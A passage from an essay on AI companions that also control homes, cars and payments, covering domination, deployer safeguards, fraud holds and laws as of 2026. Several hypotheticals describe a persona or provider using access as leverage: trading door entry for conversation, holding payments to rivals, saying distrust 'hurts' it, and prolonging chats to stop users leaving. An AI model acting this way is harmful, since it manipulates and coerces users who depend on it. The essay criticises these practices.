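Pettit argues, against the common view, that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave can do so only because his master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit concludes that the master's power to interfere makes the slave unfree, and he calls this condition domination.

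On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. "Arbitrarily" means as it pleases, with nothing forcing it to consider the other's interests. A kind master's power is just as arbitrary, because only his own will keeps him kind. The slave therefore has reason to flatter him and watch his moods even while being treated well.

Emerson also held that one party can have power over another without demanding anything, but he was describing how relationships work. Pettit makes the moral claim that this kind of power wrongs the person under it. If he is right, Maria's provider cannot answer her complaint by saying that it has never locked anyone out. It would have to show what prevents it from locking people out.

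The argument fits coercive control better than it fits a chatbot. A woman whose partner can stop her car from his phone is under his power even on days when he doesn't use it, and she may plan her journeys with that in mind. A provider that can close Maria's account also has real power over her, because it can take away a companion she loves, but it can't stop her from going to work or talking to another chatbot.

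It is harder to say whether the model could dominate anyone. Pettit thinks that only an agent can dominate, meaning a person, a group or an institution, so a lock that jams does not dominate the person outside. People disagree about whether a model that decides for itself when to open a door is an agent in this sense. Maria could have a complaint either way, because the company that installed the model is an agent and could have chosen not to let the model make that decision.

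### Banks, landlords and the right to appeal

Critics can object that this argument applies too broadly. A bank can freeze a customer's account, a landlord can decline to renew a lease, and an employer can dismiss someone who has a mortgage to pay. If merely being able to do these things is wrong, then nearly everyone in a modern economy is wronging somebody, even kind landlords. We seem to learn nothing about Maria's AI in particular from a moral complaint that applies to nearly everyone.

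Pettit's answer depends on the word "arbitrarily". In many countries, a landlord who wants a tenant out must give notice and a reason, and go to court if the tenant refuses to leave. A bank customer can often take a complaint to a regulator or an ombudsman, an official who settles disputes without a lawsuit. The landlord and the bank still have power, but they must answer to someone who does not work for them for how they use it. They resemble the slave's master only to the extent that these protections fail.

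This reply makes domination a matter of degree, which seems right. A tenant with a right to a hearing but no money for a lawyer is better off than one with no rights, though she may still be afraid to complain about the damp. On this view, banks and landlords in places without such laws wrong people, and many of their customers and tenants would agree.

By this standard, the companies that control people's accounts do badly. Apple restored Paris Buttfield-Addison's account only after attention from the press, which is no substitute for a right of appeal, and Brandon Jackson had to wait for Amazon to reconsider its own decision. A borrower in India whose bank wrongly locks her phone will have a clearer claim from January 2027, when the new rules on lockouts take effect.

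Defenders of the companies could argue that competition also limits their leverage, just as tenants have less to fear from a landlord when there are many empty flats nearby. But a rival provider can do little for Maria on the night a suspension locks her out of her home.

Someone who rejects Pettit's argument can still worry about unused power, but has to ask how likely a company is to use it and how much damage that would do. On that view, a company with a long record of treating customers fairly would have a good defense. To someone who accepts the argument, the record matters less than whether Maria could make the company reopen her door if it had wrongly locked her out.

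## Limits that deployers can set

A deployer, the company or institution that provides an AI system and sets its permissions, can give up much of its power over Maria before any dispute arises. For example, it could leave her a metal key or promise that a person will review every refusal. The table lists seven such limits and their probable effects. The entries are judgments based on the research on chatbots, lockouts and switching, because nobody seems to have tested these limits in a product that both offers companionship and controls people's access to things.

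| Limit | Attachment | Control | Switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to essentials never depends on conversation or a companion subscription | Slightly lower | Lower | Lower |
| A key, manual mode or direct bank access always works | No change | Much lower | Little change |
| The persona does not decide or bargain over access | No change | Harder to exploit | No change |
| Refusals follow published rules, with a log and a human appeal | No change | Less arbitrary | No change |
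| The AI seeks less of a relationship where it controls essentials | Slightly lower | No change | Slightly lower |
| Each member of a household has separate rights | No change | Lower, mainly for a partner | Little change |
| Data and settings can move, and shutdown comes with notice | No change | Slightly lower | Much lower |

### Separating the door from the companion

If a company sells the lock and the companion under separate contracts and at separate prices, Maria can cancel the companion and keep the lock, so the company cannot use her front door to keep her paying for evening conversations. If buttons also do everything that voice commands do, she never has to talk to the AI to get in. In the invented example of her switching costs, leaving the companion would then cost her about $60 instead of $634.

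Someone still has to pay for the servers behind the lock, so its price would probably rise. Credit is a harder problem, because lenders such as Fenix rely on being able to cut people off. If companies may never cut off anything essential, some people who cannot pay in advance will not get it at all. India's new lending rules offer a compromise by letting a bank lock a phone only when the borrower falls behind on the loan that paid for it. By the same principle, Maria's provider could suspend her lock's remote features if she stopped paying for the lock, but not if she had paid for it and only cancelled her companion.

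A backup protects the user even if the provider breaks its promises. It could be a metal key, a steering wheel or an ordinary bank login, as long as it works without the AI, an internet connection or the provider's permission. A backup costs little for a lock and almost nothing for a bank account, but a self-driving car would have to keep controls that the manufacturer may want to remove.

A manual backup is least useful to the people who most need the AI. A blind passenger cannot take over the driving, and someone with severe arthritis may be unable to turn a key. Even a licensed driver may be badly out of practice after five years of being driven to work. For these people the backup must be another service or a person, such as a support worker who can open the door remotely. Either option costs far more than a key, and they would still depend on others.

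A deployer can also keep the persona Maria talks to out of decisions about access. A separate program would check her code and open the door. The persona could relay her request and the answer, but it could not change the answer and would have no access to her billing status. It could not offer to open the door in return for ten more minutes of conversation, and she would have no reason to humor it.

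The drawback is that the AI can no longer use its judgment. If Maria forgets her code on a freezing night, an AI that knows her voice and habits might decide to let her in. But a burglar with a recording of her voice and a good story could persuade it to open the door too. It would be safer for the persona to connect her to a person who can check her identity.

### Published rules and a right of appeal

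When a provider refuses Maria something, it should be able to cite a rule she could have read beforehand. It should also record the time, the rule and who or what applied it, and let her appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. A week is too long to wait for an appeal about a front door, so the deadline should be closer to the one hour that India gives banks to unlock a phone after payment. The provider would still control the door but would have to justify using that control, which answers part of Pettit's complaint about arbitrary power.

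AI developers disagree about how far rules should replace judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to behave, generally favors judgment because rules cannot anticipate every situation. But it accepts that clear rules make most sense when mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the AI will do. Locking someone out of her home at night seems that serious. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that publishing rules helps people tell whether an AI's behavior is a mistake or what the company intended. A company that has published its rules also has to change them openly.

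Providers need staff at all hours to handle appeals, and published rules can help thieves and fraudsters as well as customers. The records are a more serious worry, because a log of refusals at Maria's door shows when she came home, and companies do lose personal data. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes how a hacker stole a large database of conversations, many of them sexually explicit, from the companion service Muah.ai. Maria's provider could reduce the danger by logging only refusals, showing them only to the person it refused, and deleting them once the time for an appeal has passed.

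### A cooler manner where the stakes are high

Deployers could make an assistant that controls access to a car, a home or money polite without letting it claim to have missed the user or invite them to confide in it. This limit is supported partly by Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which people grew slightly more attached to a warm chatbot than to a cold one but found it no more helpful. A cooler assistant would therefore probably do its job just as well.

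But it might be worse company, which matters to someone who is housebound and talks to few other people. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that human-like qualities are essential to a companion's purpose, and that the benefits and harms presumably grow together. They add that people see human qualities in anything that talks, and that a language model picks them up from human writing even if its developer doesn't intend it to. Developers may therefore be unable to remove these qualities completely.

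Deployers can turn down an AI's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did with a steering vector. It is less clear whether they should, because no study has shown that warmth does more harm when the AI also controls a door. The evidence better supports a narrower rule. The AI may be as friendly as the user likes in ordinary conversation, but it must be neutral when the user asks for access, approves a payment or tries to cancel, because the company can profit from the user's fondness at those moments.

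### Separate rights at home, and a way out

*Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), an IBM guide for designers, gives the hypothetical example of Jessica, who asks her partner, Sue, to set up a smart speaker. Sue creates the login. After the relationship becomes abusive, Jessica gets a restraining order, but Sue is still logged in and plays threatening messages through the speaker. Jessica does not know how to remove Sue's access.

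With separate rights, each adult would have a private login and could open the door without anyone else's permission. Nobody could read another person's conversations with the AI. The system would alert people inside the home when someone outside was using it, and any resident could end the access of a person who had moved out. Setting this up takes more effort than sharing one password, and parents would still need some control over a young child's account.

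Disabling a device can be dangerous if the abuser notices. Burne James and colleagues quote experts who warn that it "may trigger enhanced violence". A company also cannot easily tell which of two people is the abuser, and a violent partner could use the same button to remove his victim's access. The guide therefore advises against automatic measures such as reporting suspected abuse to the police, and recommends giving victims information and options instead. For example, a company could let a victim see who has access without alerting anyone else, so that she can choose when to act.

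Maria could switch providers more easily if she could take her saved memories, routines and payment list with her in a format the new provider's software could read. Her lock and car would also have to accept commands from the new assistant. Otherwise it could talk with her but not operate them. These features cost money to build and make it easier for customers to leave for a competitor, so a company has little reason to offer them unless customers demand them or the law requires them.

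Notice before a shutdown gives people time to prepare practically and emotionally. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from the app in June 2026 and 90 days' notice before removing o3 in August. It gave GPT-4o users only about two weeks, from January 29 to February 13.

Those notices came from a company that was still in business. A promise of three months' notice would have done little for Moxie's owners once Embodied had no money to run the servers. To make such a promise reliable, a provider would have to set aside the money or release software that lets the product run without the provider's servers.

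### A car that will not start for a drunk owner

Suppose Maria tries to drive home after drinking at a party, but her car will not start because a sensor detects alcohol on her breath. Few people would call this leverage, because she could kill someone who had no say in whether she drove. American courts already order some convicted drunk drivers to fit a breath-testing device that can stop their cars from starting. In 2021 Congress told the road safety regulator to write a standard for similar technology in new cars, but the regulator missed the November 2024 deadline.

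The refusal conflicts with the rule that a manual mode should always work, because a key that always starts the car would start it for a drunk driver too. Deployers can reconcile the two by protecting Maria's need to get home safely instead of her use of this particular car. The car could call a taxi from any company. Its doors, heating and phone should keep working, so that she isn't stranded in the cold while she waits.

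Even a low false alarm rate can make most of the sensor's refusals mistakes. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 attempts to start a car involve a drunk driver, and that the sensor catches 48 of them. If it also wrongly stops 1% of the 9,950 sober drivers, or about 100 people, two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly stop about 10 sober drivers, and roughly one refusal in six would be a mistake.

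Maria should be able to retake the test and to reach a person who can release the car in an emergency. A woman who has had two glasses of wine and is running from a violent partner may be safer driving away than staying. Some drunk drivers would lie about an emergency, and a few would not be caught. The company could keep a record of each release so that a driver who lied would have to answer for it later.

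The conversational AI should have no part in deciding whether a driver is too drunk to start the car, because it might mistake slurred speech caused by a stroke or a disability for drunkenness. It also should not plead with the driver. It only needs to tell them their alcohol reading, the limit and when they can try again.

The same refusal could become leverage if the company kept the car locked the next morning until she bought a safety subscription, or offered no way home except its own robotaxi at triple the usual price. A useful test is what would end the refusal. If she only has to sober up, the refusal is a response to the danger, but if she has to pay the company or apologize to the assistant, the company is using her need for the car to get something else.

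A carmaker that also runs robotaxis might honestly want to prevent crashes and still profit every time its AI refuses to let someone drive. Letting the driver choose any taxi company would remove much of that profit without making the road less safe.

### A payment that looks like fraud

Suppose Maria asks the AI to send $2,000 to an account she has never used, and the request resembles a common scam. She is mostly risking her own money, so the case for overruling her is weaker than in the car. But money sent to a criminal often can't be recovered, and a delay usually does little harm.

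If *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the amount she would lose and *c* the cost of delaying an honest payment, a hold does more good than harm on average when

*pL > (1 − p)c*

If the delay would cost her $50, a hold is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds about 2.4%. If it would cost her a $1,000 apartment deposit, the chance must exceed 33%. The AI may not know about the apartment, so it should ask her what the payment is for. It should also keep the hold short, because the cost of waiting tends to grow.

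British banks already work under rules of this kind. Since October 2024 they have been allowed to delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must generally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and cover any resulting interest or charges. This compensation gives banks a reason not to hold payments carelessly.

An AI can detect an unusual payment without identifying the reason for it. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided not to take it, and each calls for a different response. If Maria makes an unusual payment, she may be sending money to a scammer, or moving it to a new account so that she can leave an abusive partner. Alerting a family member could protect her in the first case and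 endanger her in the second. The AI should therefore contact only people she has chosen, and let her change the list privately.

If a user still wants to make a payment after hearing the AI's scam warning and waiting out a short hold, the payment should go through. She should also be able to pay through her bank in the meantime. The best objection is that scammers coach their victims and would tell her to use the bank's app. But the bank has its own fraud checks, and an AI that could block every route to her money would have a power over her that she could not escape when it was wrong.

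A hold on a user's payment becomes leverage when it serves the provider. The provider might delay her first payment to a rival assistant as "suspicious", or release her money only if she agreed to keep it in the provider's own wallet. It might also have the persona say that her lack of trust hurts it. A single hold would rarely prove that the provider was acting for its own benefit, but an outside auditor could compare how often it holds payments to competitors with how often it holds payments of the same size to other new recipients.

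### What developers tell their models about reliance

Companies that build AI models publish documents on how the models should treat people who rely on them. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that people "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want Claude to write code but not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, not out of compulsion.

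This standard fits the wheelchair user, who would readily endorse her reliance on her chair. It also separates two parts of Maria's dependence. She would probably endorse relying on a lock that works, but not being stuck with a provider she has come to dislike. But the AI usually has to guess what she would endorse, and its developer and deployer may both profit if it overestimates how much dependence she would endorse.

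The constitution also covers businesses that build products with Claude, called operators. An operator may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against users. By default, and whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not manipulate them against their interests by threatening them, creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions, and it should always direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. A carmaker therefore may not tell Claude to refuse Maria her car unless she renews her subscription.

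Claude's constitution requires it to be open about declining a task, but does not require it to give its reasons. That may be sensible in a conversation, where the user can ask someone else, but it would not be enough when an AI controls a front door, because a resident cannot appeal against a reason she has never heard. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models do not fully fit it.

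OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, deals with attachment and control in separate places. A section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, discourages language that could increase a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It has the highest level of authority, so neither a business nor a user can override it. Under principles for AI agents added a month earlier, an agent should act only within limits the user has agreed to, including limits on costs. The agent should also prefer reversible actions and tell the user about any irreversible ones. The most recent update in OpenAI's release notes, from August 18, 2026, clarifies how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

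OpenAI has also committed to optimizing the model's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for extra time that doesn't benefit the user. Its standard safety tests for new models now include emotional reliance, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The tests can help the company notice that a model encourages dependence before releasing it.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. A larger gap is that these documents mostly govern the model, while OpenAI notes that a product also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. Amazon itself decided to suspend Brandon Jackson's account. Even a perfectly behaved Alexa could not have reversed that decision, so helping him would have required a rule about accounts.

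### What the law covers in late 2026

Most of the relevant laws deal with either attachment or control, and the table shows how far each one goes.

| Law | Attachment | Control of access | Leaving a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Only where manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | Only where manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | No |
| EU Data Act | No | Gives people their data, but not command of the device | Yes |
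| California and New York companion laws | Partly, through reminders and crisis measures | No | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Yes | No direct rule | Yes |
| California's law on remote access to cars | No | Yes, against an abuser | No |

China regulates attachment most directly, through rules that took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not induce emotional dependency, damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction must see a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop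 promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, which would outlaw the attempts to stop users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

Several of the Chinese rules resemble the limits above. Users can copy their chat history, appeal through a convenient channel and expect notice before a service closes. If Maria's household AI were sold in China, the rules would probably cover it because of its evening conversations, but they don't guarantee that her door would open during an appeal. Customer service and work assistants are exempt, and an assistant that only carried out commands in a car would probably fall outside the rules too. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* treats the risks of AI agents, such as unauthorized actions, separately from those of companions.

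The rules could also do harm. A provider that detects a grave danger, such as a risk of suicide or a major loss of property, must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If the emergency contact is an abusive partner, this message could reveal the user's plan to leave. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

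American law is narrower. Just Security describes it as a patchwork of state laws centered on protecting children and preventing suicide, and argues that the country should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age. California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI, maintain measures against content that encourages self-harm, and report annually to the state, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the reports begin in July 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*). People harmed by a violation can sue, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this could lead to large damage claims.

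SB 243 covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time, but exempts those used only for certain tasks (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). It also exempts a stand-alone smart speaker that does not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response. The law would cover Maria's companion, and its requirements would be the same if the companion did not control her door. In September 2026, California added laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

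New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, applies to users of all ages. Companies must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and remind users at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. A reminder may do little for Maria, who is fond of her companion even though she already knows it is an AI.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

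In principle the ban applies whether an AI works through affection or by controlling a lock, but it fits dependence poorly. Teo and colleagues argue that the act does not suit harms that arise from a relationship and build up over time, possibly without anyone intending them. The relationship may also make a user vulnerable. Maria might belong to no protected group when she first opens the app, and still be easy to exploit two years later. It is also unclear whether the ban covers an open threat. If a company tells her to pay more or find another way into her house, it is pressuring her without deceiving her.

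Regulators have acted sooner against some companion companies under privacy law. Browning reports that in May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million for unclear privacy notices, the lack of a proper legal basis for using people's data, and missing age checks. The fine was more than a hundred times the largest fine under China's companion rules, though none of the violations concerned how attached users became.

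Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, people who use a connected product, such as a car or a smart lock, have a right to the data it generates and can have that data sent to another company. The act also covers voice assistants that interact with such products. Maria could therefore give a rival assistant the record of how she uses her lock, but the act does not require that the lock accept the rival's commands. Other provisions make switching cloud services easier and abolish switching charges from January 12, 2027, though it is uncertain whether they cover a consumer's AI companion.

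California's SB 1394, passed in 2024, covers cars that an abuser can track or control remotely. When a survivor asks, the manufacturer must cut off the other person's access within two business days. The survivor must show ownership of the car or a legal right to it, which may require a court order if the title is in the partner's name. This is the clearest legal version of separate rights for members of a household, although two business days is a long wait for someone trying to leave immediately.

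None of these laws was designed for a product that both creates attachment and controls access. The closest fit may be an older law, the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits companies from using "undue influence" on consumers. It defines this as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits a person's ability to make an informed decision. A provider could hold such a position because Maria is fond of its AI, because the AI controls her door, or both. The directive also treats heavy obstacles to cancelling a contract or switching to a competitor as a sign of an aggressive practice. Courts would still have to decide how much pressure is too much when it comes from an AI that the user is fond of and that controls her access.
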